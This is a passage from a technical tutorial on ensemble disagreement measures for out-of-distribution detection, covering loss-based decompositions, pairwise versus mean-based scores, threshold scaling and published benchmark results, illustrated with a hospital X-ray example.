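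The construction works on the whole ensemble:

1. Average the members' predictions to get m.
2. Suppose that one member is right, so that the true class follows its prediction p. Calculate how much more loss to expect from announcing m than from announcing p.
3. Repeat this for every member and average the results.

If the members differ a lot, using the average forecast instead of whichever member is right gives a high excess loss. The choice of loss determines the measure. Below, f is the forecast, y is the true class and c* is the top class of m.

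| Loss | Definition | Resulting measure | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −ln f(y) | Average of KL(p‖m) | 0.704 | 0.073 |
| Brier | Squared distance from f to a vector with 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere | Average squared distance from p to m | 0.482 | 0.043 |
| Zero-one | 0 if y is the top class of f, otherwise 1 | Average of max p(c) − p(c*) | 0.567 | 0 |

All three measures are 0 on P and Q. The log-loss version is mutual information, which is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The Brier version is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) trains five networks from different seeds and uses this sum as the ensemble's out-of-distribution score.

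The zero-one version is 0 whenever all members have the same top class c*, as they do on S. In that case c* also has the highest average probability, so each member's largest probability is its p(c*) and every difference in the average is 0, however much the members' confidence varies. Log loss and Brier loss are strictly proper, so their measures are 0 only if all the members' predictions are identical. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on a forecast's top class.

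When the top labels differ, the zero-one measure is more informative than label mismatch. The near-identical predictions (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) and (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) have a mismatch of 1, but their zero-one disagreement is only 0.01 because each gives the other's top label almost as much probability as its own.

Hofman and colleagues argue that no measure in the family is best for every task, and that the loss should be chosen to suit the task. In their active-learning experiments on digits and medical images, the zero-one measure chose the most useful examples to label. They attribute this to its focus on inputs whose predicted class is in dispute. A novelty detector, however, needs to flag unfamiliar inputs. When ensemble members give the same label with very different confidence, the input may still be unfamiliar, but the zero-one measure ignores the difference in confidence.

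Step 2 assumes that one of the members is right. This assumption fails for novel classes, as does the theory borrowed from active learning. Țifrea and colleagues raise a related objection to using variance with ERD. Variance is a sensible estimate of uncertainty if the members are random samples from one process, but ERD deliberately gives each member a different label to learn. The formulas still produce usable scores for such an ensemble, but the scores no longer measure how much the ensemble has left to learn.

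### Which classes the members disagree about

A single number doesn't tell the hospital's experts what the disagreement is about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide mutual information among the classes. If m(c) is the members' average probability for class c and Var(c) is the variance of those probabilities, the contribution of class c is

C(c) = Var(c) / (2 m(c)).

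Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. It is roughly the sum over classes of Var(c)/(2 m(c)), where m(c) and Var(c) are the mean and variance of the members' probabilities for class c. The formula comes from approximating each member's entropy near the average prediction. The first-order terms cancel because the members' deviations from the average sum to zero. The second-order terms leave the variances, weighted by half the curvature of entropy, which is −1/m(c) for class c.

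On input S, the variance is 0.0289 for the first class and 0.0072 for each of the others. The first class has four times the variance of each other class but also four times the average probability (0.667 against 0.167), so each of the three classes contributes 0.0217. The sum is 0.065, a little below the exact mutual information of 0.073. The variances here use a divisor of K, the number of members, whereas Toure and Stephens divide by one less than the number of predictions. The choice makes little difference with their 30 predictions per input, but with three members their divisor would raise the sum to 0.098.

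Plain variance is always small for rare classes, even when the members disagree sharply, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If a class's average probability is m, its variance is at most m(1 − m), so a class with an average of 0.01 can't have a variance above 0.0099. The upper limit of C(c) is (1 − m)/2, which stays close to ½ for rare classes.

For example, suppose that nine of ten members give tuberculosis a probability of 0 and the tenth gives it 0.10. The average is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0009. The variance is the same for a common condition to which half the members give 0.47 and the other half 0.53. Yet the disagreement about the common condition is trivial, whereas the one about tuberculosis is over whether the disease is possible at all. Tuberculosis contributes 0.045, which is 50 times the common condition's contribution of 0.0009.

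The approximation is less accurate in just this kind of case. The exact contribution of a class to mutual information is the average of p(c) ln( p(c)/m(c) ), which is 0.023 for tuberculosis, about half the approximate value. Toure and Stephens provide a warning sign. If M3 is the average cubed deviation from m(c), they compute

|M3| / (3 m(c) Var(c))

and treat a class's contribution as unreliable when the result is above about 0.3. Here it is 2.7. The exact formula needs no such check, but it falls to zero as a class becomes rarer, which is why Toure and Stephens prefer their version.

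Their main test was on photographs of retinas, where missing severe disease is worse than raising a false alarm. The model could refer uncertain cases to a doctor. When it chose these cases using the contributions of the severe grades, the risk on the cases it kept was 34.7% lower than when it used mutual information. This result concerns errors on known diseases, so it doesn't show that the contributions help to find new ones. They could still help the hospital after an X-ray has been flagged, by showing the experts which known conditions the members confuse it with.

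### Comparing raw scores instead of probabilities

Softmax removes some differences between members' raw scores (logits), because adding a constant to all of a member's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged. The earlier outputs (2.89, 0, 0) and (−7.11, −10, −10) therefore score 0 on every measure above, although the straight-line distance between them is 17.3.

Softmax also shrinks differences in raw scores when members are very confident. Raw scores of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) give top probabilities of 0.9999 and almost exactly 1. The total variation is 0.0001, although one member's top score is twice the other's.

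*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) uses raw scores to measure disagreement within a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each random draw of all the weights gives a slightly different classifier, and Raina treats 500 such draws as the members. Raina uses raw scores because softmax probabilities are often overconfident on OOD inputs, and because the largest raw score had already proved better than the largest probability at detecting OOD inputs with single networks.

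The method first finds the class that the draws predict on average and takes each draw's raw score z for that class. It replaces zero and negative values with a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁵, because the formulas require positive numbers. It then divides each z by the sum over all draws to get shares w, and computes one of three scores:

- The disagreement score is 1 / Σ w². Despite its name, it is highest when the draws agree. It equals the number of draws if all shares are equal, and 1 if a single draw has everything.
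- The weight entropy, −Σ w ln w, is also highest when the draws agree.
- The standard deviation of ln z is zero when they agree and rises as they diverge.

The first two therefore need their signs reversed before a detector can treat high values as suspicious. With three draws and raw scores of 6, 3 and 3, the shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the disagreement score is 2.67 out of a possible 3.

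Raina borrowed these formulas from research on generative models, where they apply to likelihoods. There is a good argument for applying them to probabilities. If every draw gives a label the same probability, observing that label gives no evidence about which draws are better, and the more unequal the probabilities are, the more evidence it gives. Raw scores aren't probabilities, so this argument doesn't apply to them, and Raina offers the scores only as a proxy. The evidence for the method is therefore its performance in Raina's experiments, where it usually detected OOD inputs better than mutual information did. For the experiments on CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the spread of the last layer's weights by 100 to make the draws vary more, so the results may not hold for an ordinary ensemble.

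Adding 10 to all the raw scores in the example changes no prediction, but it raises the disagreement score from 2.67 to 2.97. The constant that replaces negative raw scores can also affect the result, which is the same problem that clipping has. For raw scores of 8, 4 and −1, the standard deviation of ln z is about 21 with a constant of 10⁻¹⁵ and about 5 with 0.001. However, Raina found negative values to be rare for both ID and OOD inputs. The method also uses only one class's score, so it doesn't measure how the draws divide their scores among the other classes.

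Separately trained members may also differ in the constant they add to all their raw scores, even on ordinary X-rays, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax output and so does not directly fix that constant. One remedy is to subtract each member's average raw score before comparing the vectors, which gives a distance of 4.09 for a pair on R, and 1.46, 1.79 and 0.33 for the three pairs on S. Subtracting the average discards the overall level of the scores but keeps the differences that softmax squeezes together. It also brings back KL's sensitivity to tiny probabilities, because a hundredfold cut in a probability lowers the corresponding raw score by 4.6 relative to the others.

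### Choosing a measure

No measure of disagreement between the members' probabilities can detect uncertainty that all members share, so the table lists only the blind spots that differ between measures.

| Measure | Range | Blind spot or weakness | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label mismatch | 0 or 1 | All differences in confidence | Members that output only labels |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Ratios between small probabilities | A general-purpose score, easy to interpret |
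| Squared distance | 0 to 2 | Differences spread over many classes, and disputes about rare ones | Problems with few classes of similar frequency |
| KL divergence | 0 to ∞ | Tiny probabilities can dominate; depends on order | When ruling out a class is meaningful, with ε and the order recorded |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to ln 2 | Responds less than KL when one member nearly rules out a class | A logarithmic measure that needs no clipping |
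| Zero-one disagreement | 0 to 1 | Everything except disputes over the top class | Choosing which examples to label |
| Per-class contributions | 0 to ½ per class | Inaccurate when one member stands far apart from the rest | Showing experts which classes are in dispute |
| Distance between raw scores | 0 to ∞ | Depends on constants that training does not fix | Very confident members, after subtracting each one's average |

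## Combining the members into one score

With five members, a pairwise measure produces ten numbers for each input, but the detector needs a single score. ERD averages the ten. Most earlier ensemble detectors, including the original deep ensembles, average the members' predictions instead and take the entropy of the result. Țifrea and colleagues argue that averaging the predictions before computing a score discards the information a diverse ensemble provides.

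### Measure first or average first

Let p₁, …, p_K be the members' predictions for one input. ERD's score, the average pairwise disagreement, is

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ TV(p_i, p_j), summing once over each pair of different members.

The alternative is to average the predictions, m = (1/K) Σ p_i, and then compute the entropy of that average, H(m). The table shows both for the four example inputs, along with the average of the members' entropies and the mutual information, which is H(m) minus that average entropy.

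| Input | Average pairwise total variation | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1.089 | 1.089 | 0 |
| R | 0.850 | 1.099 | 0.394 | 0.704 |
| S | 0.267 | 0.868 | 0.795 | 0.073 |

The entropy of the average hardly separates Q from R because both averages are close to uniform. The members all give the same near-uniform prediction on Q, while on R they make confident predictions that conflict. A slightly blurrier version of Q, with predictions of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), would shrink the entropy gap from 0.01 to 0.0001. Pairwise disagreement is 0 for Q and 0.85 for R. The two scores also rank Q and S in opposite orders.

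This favours the pairwise score only if it is harmless to miss inputs that every member is unsure about. If Q shows a new disease, only the entropy of the average can detect it.

The order of averaging and scoring also matters for scores that need only one prediction, such as one minus the top probability. Averaging the members' scores gives 0.10 for both P and R, whereas scoring their average prediction gives 0.10 for P and 0.67 for R. *COOkeD* (2025), which builds ensembles from classifiers of different kinds, compared such combinations and found that averaging the members' top probabilities was consistently the worst. It attributes this to the average not capturing disagreement.

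Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the options more generally. A divergence compares two predictions, each of which can be either an individual member's prediction, with the results averaged over the members, or the average prediction m. Using members' predictions for both gives a pairwise score, and using them for one and m for the other gives a mean-based score. Using m for both always gives zero, so a detector that has only the average prediction cannot measure disagreement, although it can still measure doubt.

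### The geometric argument and its assumptions

Țifrea and colleagues support the pairwise score with a sketch of a two-class problem in which every member is a linear classifier, so its decision boundary is a straight line. The average of the members has its own boundary. The entropy of the average is highest on that boundary and falls with distance from it, so any threshold flags a band around that boundary. Pairwise disagreement, which in the sketch means that two members choose different classes, flags the region between the members' boundaries. The band has to be wide to cover novel inputs in that region, and it then also covers many familiar inputs on which all the members agree. The entropy score therefore has a higher false alarm rate at the same detection rate.

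For example, suppose two members classify points in the plane, and their raw scores for the positive class are y − x and y + x, with 0 for the negative class. Their boundaries are the two diagonals through the origin. The average raw score for the positive class is y, so the averaged boundary is the horizontal axis.

- At the point (5, 3), the raw scores are −2 and 8, and the members choose different classes.
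- At (0, 1), both raw scores are 1, and the members agree.

A band must extend three units from the axis to reach (5, 3), so it also covers (0, 1). Pairwise disagreement flags only (5, 3).

The argument assumes that novel inputs lie between the members' boundaries. ERD's training is designed to make this happen, but ordinary training is not. If all the boundaries nearly coincide, almost no inputs lie between them, and the pairwise score flags very few.

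It also assumes that the average of the members is itself a linear classifier. This is true of averaged raw scores, as in the example, but the entropy score uses averaged probabilities. At (5, 3), the members give the positive class probabilities of 0.12 and 1.00, which average to 0.56, with an entropy of 0.686. At (0, 1), both give 0.73, with an entropy of 0.582. The entropy score therefore correctly ranks the disputed point higher. The flagged region widens where the members disagree confidently, so it is not a band of constant width.

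A weaker form of the argument still holds. At (0, 0.2), both members give the positive class a probability of 0.55, and the entropy is 0.688, slightly higher than at (5, 3), where the members disagree. Any entropy threshold that flags (5, 3) must therefore also flag (0, 0.2), although the members agree there. This is the same confusion between Q and R, and it is a better reason to prefer pairwise disagreement than the shape of the band is.

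### How pairwise and mean-based scores are related

Comparing members with one another and comparing each with their average are closely related, and for some measures they are the same thing up to a constant. Mutual information has both an entropy form and a divergence form:

I = H(m) − (1/K) Σ H(p_i) = (1/K) Σ KL(p_i‖m).

This follows from writing KL(p_i‖m) as Σ p_i(c) ln p_i(c) − Σ p_i(c) ln m(c). Averaged over the members, the first term becomes minus the average entropy, and the second, including its minus sign, becomes H(m), because the average of p_i(c) is m(c). *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) uses the divergence form to explain why mutual information measures an ensemble's diversity. With two members, mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions.

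The link to pairwise KL takes one more step. Choose any fixed prediction r and measure the members' average divergence from it:

(1/K) Σ KL(p_i‖r) = I + KL(m‖r).

This holds because KL(p_i‖r) − KL(p_i‖m) equals Σ p_i(c) ln( m(c)/r(c) ), and averaging over the members replaces p_i(c) with m(c). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) uses the same split to divide an expected loss into bias, variance and entropy. The mutual information is the variance term, and the divergence from m to the fixed prediction r is the bias term.

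Now let r be each member in turn and average the results:

(1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i‖p_j) = I + (1/K) Σ KL(m‖p_j).

The left side is the mean pairwise KL divergence over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The last term is the reverse mutual information, which swaps the order of the average and the members. On S, mutual information is 0.073 and the reverse term is 0.089, for a total of 0.162. Calculating the left side directly gives the same total, since the six divergences between different members add up to 1.457, the three self-pairs add zero, and 1.457/9 = 0.162.

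Leaving out the self-pairs means dividing by K(K − 1) instead of K², which multiplies the score by K/(K − 1). With three members the factor is 1.5, and the score on S becomes 0.243. If K is fixed, the ranking of inputs stays the same, but the threshold must be multiplied by the same factor.

### Why the reverse term matters

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, prefer the pairwise form because mutual information treats the average prediction as the truth, even though the average may not match any plausible model. They imagine a machine that always shows the same colour, either red or green, when someone presses a button, but that nobody has tried yet. One model is certain of red and another of green, while their average gives each colour a probability of one half, which is wrong in either case.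 Mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693, but the pairwise KL divergence is infinite, because a model that is certain of the wrong colour has an infinite log loss.

They consider an infinite value correct for uncertainty about the machine. It is less convenient for a novelty detector, because tiny probabilities can easily dominate KL divergence. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, notes that only comparison with the average guarantees finite values. This is because the average m(c) is always at least p_i(c)/K, so no member can give a class much probability while the average gives it almost none.

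Pairwise KL is sensitive to tiny probabilities almost entirely because of the reverse term. In the earlier example, when one of the two members needlessly lowered its tuberculosis probability from 0.001 to 0.00001, their mutual information rose only from 0.016 to 0.018, while the reverse term rose from about 0.03 to 0.09.

That sensitivity can also reveal differences that mutual information misses. In an invented two-class example, two ensembles have four members each. In the first, two members give the positive class a probability of 0.876 and two give it 0.124. In the second, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01. Both ensembles have an average of 0.50 and a mutual information of about 0.32. Their mean pairwise KL divergences, counting self-pairs, are 0.74 and 1.13. The second is higher because two of that ensemble's members each nearly rule out a class. Experiments would have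 to show whether this makes the second ensemble's input more likely to be novel.

Another score, the mean pairwise cross-entropy, is the entropy of the average plus the reverse term. It also equals the average entropy plus the mean pairwise KL divergence, so it combines the members' average uncertainty with their pairwise disagreement. On S, it is 0.868 + 0.089 = 0.957.

The 2024 paper by Schweighofer and colleagues also compared how these scores rank inputs, using ten-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 test images, mutual information, its reverse and the mean pairwise KL gave similar rankings, which the paper attributes to the identity that links them. On scene photographs from another dataset, correlations between scores were generally much lower, although these three remained among the most closely related. A hospital that compares scores only on familiar X-rays could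 therefore wrongly conclude that the choice of score matters little.

### Squared distance and total variation

Kotelevskii and Panov show that the same identity holds for every Bregman divergence. Each Bregman divergence is defined by a convex function G, and the divergence from p to q is the amount by which G(p) lies above the tangent to G at q. Choosing G(p) = Σ p(c) ln p(c) gives KL divergence, and choosing G(p) = Σ p(c)² gives squared distance.

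Squared distance is symmetric, so the forward and reverse terms are equal and the identity becomes

(1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j ‖p_i − p_j‖² = 2V, where V = (1/K) Σ ‖p_i − m‖².

V is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For K members, the mean squared distance between pairs is 2K/(K − 1) times V if no member is paired with itself. With three members the factor is 3. On S, for example, V is 0.043 and the pairwise mean is 0.130.

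For a fixed K, the choice between the variance and the mean pairwise squared distance therefore has no effect on the ranking or the AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes a detector that trains several models to predict what will happen next and uses the variance of their outputs as its score. The mean pairwise squared distance between the same outputs would give the same ranking.

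In general, the average divergence of the members from m is called Bregman information. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) uses it to detect unfamiliar images. The members are either the networks in a deep ensemble or one network's predictions on altered copies of an image.

Total variation is not a Bregman divergence and has no such identity. On S, the members' average distance from m is 0.156, while the pairwise average is 0.178 with self-pairs and 0.267 without them. With self-pairs, the pairwise average is always between one and two times the average distance from m, but the ratio varies from input to input. Replacing ERD's pairwise total variation with the average distance from m could therefore change the ranking of inputs.

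### A factor of two in ERD's formula

In the formula for ERD, Țifrea and colleagues put the factor 2/(K(K − 1)) in front of a sum over i ≠ j. The factor is correct if the sum counts each pair once, because K members form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. But i ≠ j includes both (1, 2) and (2, 1), so an implementation that follows the formula literally counts every pair twice and doubles the score.

On S the doubled score is 0.533 instead of 0.267, and on R it is 1.70. An average of total variation distances cannot exceed 1, so a reader can detect the mistake from a score above 1 but not from a smaller one.

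Doubling every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, so the usual evaluation won't reveal the error either. The error matters when someone reuses a threshold, because a threshold for the doubled score has to be twice as high. With t = 0.30, for example, the doubled score flags S but the correct score doesn't. The safest approach is to loop over pairs with i < j and to test the code on an input with a known answer, such as R.

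### Mean, median or maximum over pairs

The median or maximum of the pairwise distances can replace the mean as the score. On S the three distances are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, so the mean is 0.267, the median is 0.30 and the maximum is 0.40. On R all three summaries are 0.85. The summaries differ most when a single member disagrees with the others.

Suppose one member is faulty and predicts (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) for every X-ray. On a routine X-ray of healthy lungs, all the others predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Each pair that includes the faulty member has a distance of 0.85, and every other pair has a distance of 0.

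| K | Pairs with the faulty member | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 9 of 45 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.85 |

The maximum is 0.85, as high as the score for R, no matter how many sound members there are. A threshold high enough to ignore these cases would also make the detector ignore R. Adding a member can't lower the maximum, and a larger ensemble has more chances to include one that spoils the score. Taking the mean dilutes the fault, but the fault still raises the score of every healthy patient.

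The median filters out a faulty member when there are at least five members, but not when there are three, because the faulty member is then in two of the three pairs. It also filters out a member that is alone in being right. If only one of five members responds to the unusual shadows of a new pneumonia, the median is 0 and the patient is not flagged, whereas the maximum would flag the patient.

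The distances between members on a single input can't distinguish a faulty member from one that correctly responds to something the others miss, because they are the same in both cases. But a faulty member is also far from the others on ordinary held-out X-rays, so the hospital can compute each member's average distance from the rest over many of these and inspect any member that stands out. After replacing a faulty member, the hospital can use the mean distance across all pairs, which is a reasonable default because every pair contributes and none can dominate.

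### Averaging a single-model score

Instead of comparing the members, the detector can compute an OOD score for each member separately and average the scores. Xia and Bouganis do this with the energy score, which uses raw scores z(c):

E = −ln Σ exp(z(c)).

Low raw scores for every class give a high energy, which suggests an OOD input. Softmax removes the overall level of the raw scores, so the earlier examples (2.89, 0, 0) and (−7.11, −10, −10) give identical probabilities, but their energies are −3.0 and 7.0.

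Average energy, like average entropy, does not measure disagreement between the members' labels. Suppose that on both P and R, each member gives its chosen class a raw score of 2.89 and the other classes 0. Every energy is then −3.0, so P and R have the same average. If the lower raw scores on Q are also 0, Q's average is −1.2, higher than R's.

To explain why averaging helps even though it ignores disagreement, Xia and Bouganis treat each member as a separate detector. If each member's score is rescaled into a probability that the input is OOD, then by Jensen's inequality the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average of the members' losses. For example, if three members give a novel input probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being OOD, their losses average 0.607, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511. The gain comes from members making different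 detection mistakes, which they can do even when they agree about the label.

The inequality guarantees an improvement over the average member but not over the best one, and it concerns log loss, not AUROC. It applies to any score that can be rescaled this way, so a better single-model score is a sensible starting point. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, average energy performed best overall.

The constants that training leaves undetermined are less of a problem for average energy than for distances between raw scores. If one member adds 10 to all its raw scores on every input, its energy falls by 10 everywhere, and the average over five members falls by 2. The ranking of inputs stays the same, but the threshold must also fall by 2. Retraining even one member therefore requires a new threshold. If the constant varies between inputs, the variation affects the ranking and can improve or worsen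 it.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to another ensemble size

If K − 1 members vote for one class and the remaining member votes for another, K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. The average label mismatch is then 2/K, which means one dissenting vote gives a lower score in a larger ensemble.

| K | Average label mismatch, one dissenter | Mutual information, one fully certain dissenter | Upper limit of mutual information from K |
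|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.30 |

A threshold of 0.5 on label mismatch flags an input when one of three members disagrees with the rest, but not when one of five does. Average mismatch doesn't necessarily fall as ensembles grow, though, because a larger ensemble is also more likely to contain a member that disagrees. For example, if each member mislabels a known type of X-ray with probability 0.1, independently of the others and always as the same wrong class, then two members disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The expected score is therefore 0.18 for any ensemble size K.

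The false alarm rate at t = 0.5 still falls from 27% with three members to 8% with five and 1% with ten, because averaging over more members brings the score closer to its expected value. Real members tend to make the same mistakes, which would narrow the gaps between these rates, but there is no reason to expect the gaps to vanish.

The average value of a mean-based score also changes with the number of members, K. If the members are independent draws from the same training process, the expected variance V is (K − 1)/K of its value for a very large ensemble, or 67% with three members and 90% with ten. Leaving out self-pairs corrects this for pairwise squared distance, but it doesn't correct the change in spread that caused the different false alarm rates.

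With K members, mutual information can't exceed ln K, because m(c) is at least p_i(c)/K and so the ratio inside each KL(p_i‖m) is at most K. It also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 1.10 for the hospital's three classes, however large the ensemble. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ln K is usually the tighter limit.

*Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks* (2021) gives a tighter upper limit that uses pairwise KL divergences. For K equally weighted members, it becomes

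I ≤ ln K − (1/K) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp( −KL(p_i‖p_j) ).

On S the limit is 0.146, between the mutual information of 0.073 and the mean pairwise KL of 0.162. On R it is 0.940, between 0.704 and 1.638. Using the limit itself as a score would have the advantage that a single tiny probability can't push it past ln K, because a very large divergence only makes its exponential term vanish. The disadvantage is that its scale depends directly on K.

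A hospital that moves from three ensemble members to five has to set its threshold again, even if the measure and the training method stay the same. Scores from ERD with three members and from an ordinary ensemble with five are also on different scales, although their AUROCs can still be compared.

### Computing cost

Running the members takes far more computation than combining their outputs. Every method here needs K predictions for each input, which requires K full forward passes unless the members share part of a network. The arithmetic for combining the predictions is usually negligible for image classifiers.

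Comparing every pair of K members directly takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, each over C classes. A mean-based score takes only K, because it compares each member with the average. The difference starts to matter with hundreds of members, since ten members form 45 pairs per input but 500 form 124,750.

Even then, the identities provide shortcuts. The variance V gives the mean pairwise squared distance without comparing any pairs, and mutual information plus its reverse gives the mean pairwise KL. For total variation, one can sort the members' probabilities for each class. If the sorted values are a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_K, their pairwise differences add up to

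Σ (2i − K − 1) a_i.

For the first class on S, the sorted values are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 and the weights are −2, 0 and 2. The weighted sum is 0.80, the same as the sum of the pairwise differences, 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40. Adding the sums for all classes, halving the total and dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.267 again. Sorting takes on the order of K ln K steps per class, whereas comparing every pair takes on the order of K².

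Memory can matter more than arithmetic when the members run one after another. The entropy of the average requires storing only a running total of the predictions, and mutual information also requires a running total of the members' entropies. Average energy requires storing only one number. Sorting, or taking the median or maximum over pairs, requires all K predictions at once. For five members and 1,000 classes, that is only 5,000 numbers per input, so a hospital has little reason to choose its score by memory use.

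## What experiments show about the choice of score

Scores based on disagreement and scores based on doubt can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, so choosing between them requires testing them on real OOD inputs. The published results seem to conflict, because measuring disagreement turns a poor detector into a nearly perfect one in some tests but does worse than the entropy of a single network in others. The studies differ in how the members were trained, how confident the members were on OOD inputs, and which other scores were included, and these differences explain much of the apparent conflict.

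### Two scores on ERD ensembles

Țifrea and colleagues compared average pairwise total variation with the entropy of the average prediction on six pairs of data sets. They applied both scores to the same five-member ensembles, so random variation in training can't explain any difference between them. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the share of ID inputs the detector leaves unflagged when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

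| Known / OOD inputs | Ordinary, entropy | Ordinary, pairwise | ERD, entropy | ERD, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.97 / 88% | 0.96 / 89% | 0.86 / 85% | 0.99 / 97% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.92 / 78% | 0.91 / 78% | 0.92 / 92% | 1.00 / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.84 / 48% | 0.79 / 46% | 0.36 / 35% | 1.00 / 100% |
| SVHN, 5 classes / other 5 | 0.92 / 69% | 0.91 / 69% | 0.94 / 66% | 0.94 / 66% |
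| CIFAR-10, 5 classes / other 5 | 0.80 / 39% | 0.80 / 39% | 0.91 / 65% | 0.91 / 66% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes / other 50 | 0.78 / 35% | 0.76 / 34% | 0.63 / 38% | 0.81 / 40% |
| Average | 0.87 / 60% | 0.86 / 59% | 0.77 / 64% | 0.94 / 78% |

For ordinary ensembles, the choice between entropy and pairwise disagreement hardly matters. Entropy has the higher AUROC on five of the six pairs, usually by 0.01 or 0.02, and ties on the other. Țifrea and colleagues attribute this to the members of ordinary ensembles being too similar for a disagreement score to work well. For ERD ensembles, using pairwise disagreement instead of entropy raises the average AUROC from 0.77 to 0.94.

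One of the six dataset pairs accounts for 62% of the total gain. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and SVHN as the OOD data, the AUROC rises from 0.36 to 1.00. Without that pair, the average rises from 0.85 to 0.93.

The new score helps much less on the near OOD rows, which matter most to the hospital. On two of the three, the AUROC doesn't change. On the third it rises from 0.63 to 0.81, but at 95% detection the share of ID images left unflagged rises only from 38% to 40%.

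### Why entropy fails with many classes

An AUROC of 0.36 is worse than guessing. It means a random house number scored lower than a random familiar photograph about 64% of the time, even though the ERD members disagreed almost perfectly about the house numbers.

A likely reason is that the number of members limits the entropy when every member is confident. If five members are each certain of a different class, their average gives each of those classes a probability of 0.20, and its entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest value five fully confident members can produce. With five known classes, 1.61 is also the maximum for any input, so complete disagreement ranks at the top. With 100 known classes, entropy can reach 4.61. A familiar photograph on which every member spreads its probability evenly over the same six classes has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, and ranks above the house number.

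The gains from switching to pairwise disagreement fit this account, since they grow with the number of known classes. They are zero on both pairs with five known classes, 0.08 and 0.13 with ten, 0.18 with fifty and 0.64 with a hundred.

The two entropy figures for ERD in the first three rows are another hint, because they are almost equal (0.86 and 85%, 0.92 and 92%, 0.36 and 35%). This would happen if nearly all the OOD images had the same score, since both figures would then be the share of ID images that score below it. All of this is inference from the published results, and the pairs also differ in how closely the OOD images resemble the known ones.

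If the explanation is right, the gain does not depend on comparing members in pairs. Mutual information would also be close to ln 5 on the house numbers and close to zero on photographs that the members are uncertain about in the same way. The comparison did not include mutual information, variance, average entropy or energy. It therefore shows that a disagreement score can beat the entropy of the average when members disagree confidently, but not that pairwise total variation is the best such score.

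The hospital's ensemble has three members and three classes, so entropy reaches its maximum when each member confidently predicts a different class, as on input R. Either score would put such a patient near the top of the list. The case against using entropy with an ERD ensemble is stronger when the system distinguishes dozens of conditions.

### Ordinary ensembles on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis tested the common belief that disagreement between ordinary members is itself a sign of an unfamiliar input. They trained five ResNet-50s, larger relatives of the networks used for ERD, on 200 ImageNet classes, varying only the random seed.

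The nine OOD sets ranged from near to very far. One contained ImageNet classes similar to the 200 known ones, and others contained everyday objects, plants, textures, medical images and random noise. The means over all nine were:

| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1 | 0.845 | 66.6% |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Top probability of the average | 5 | 0.867 | 63.5% |
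| Entropy of the average | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Average energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% |

The paper doesn't specify which class is positive, so the last column could be either the share of ID images flagged or the share of OOD images missed. Lower is better in both cases.

Mutual information came last, behind even the top probability of a single network. On iNaturalist, the set of plants, its false positive rate was 90%, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. Training five networks and scoring only their disagreement, as mutual information does, could therefore give a worse detector than using one network.

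In the table, a single network scored by energy had a slightly higher AUROC than five networks scored by the entropy of their average (0.886 against 0.882). It also had a much lower false positive rate and used a fifth of the computation. Replacing entropy with energy on one network raised the AUROC by 0.026, while adding four networks and averaging their entropies raised it by 0.021.

Energy's lead did not extend to near-OOD images, which came from ImageNet classes similar to the known ones. Average energy had an AUROC of 0.776, the lowest of the five ensemble scores, while average entropy reached 0.798 and mutual information 0.779. Energy also scored below entropy in single networks (0.760 against 0.782), so averaging did not cause the gap. No score did well, and every false positive rate was above 80%.

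### Why doubtful members do not disagree

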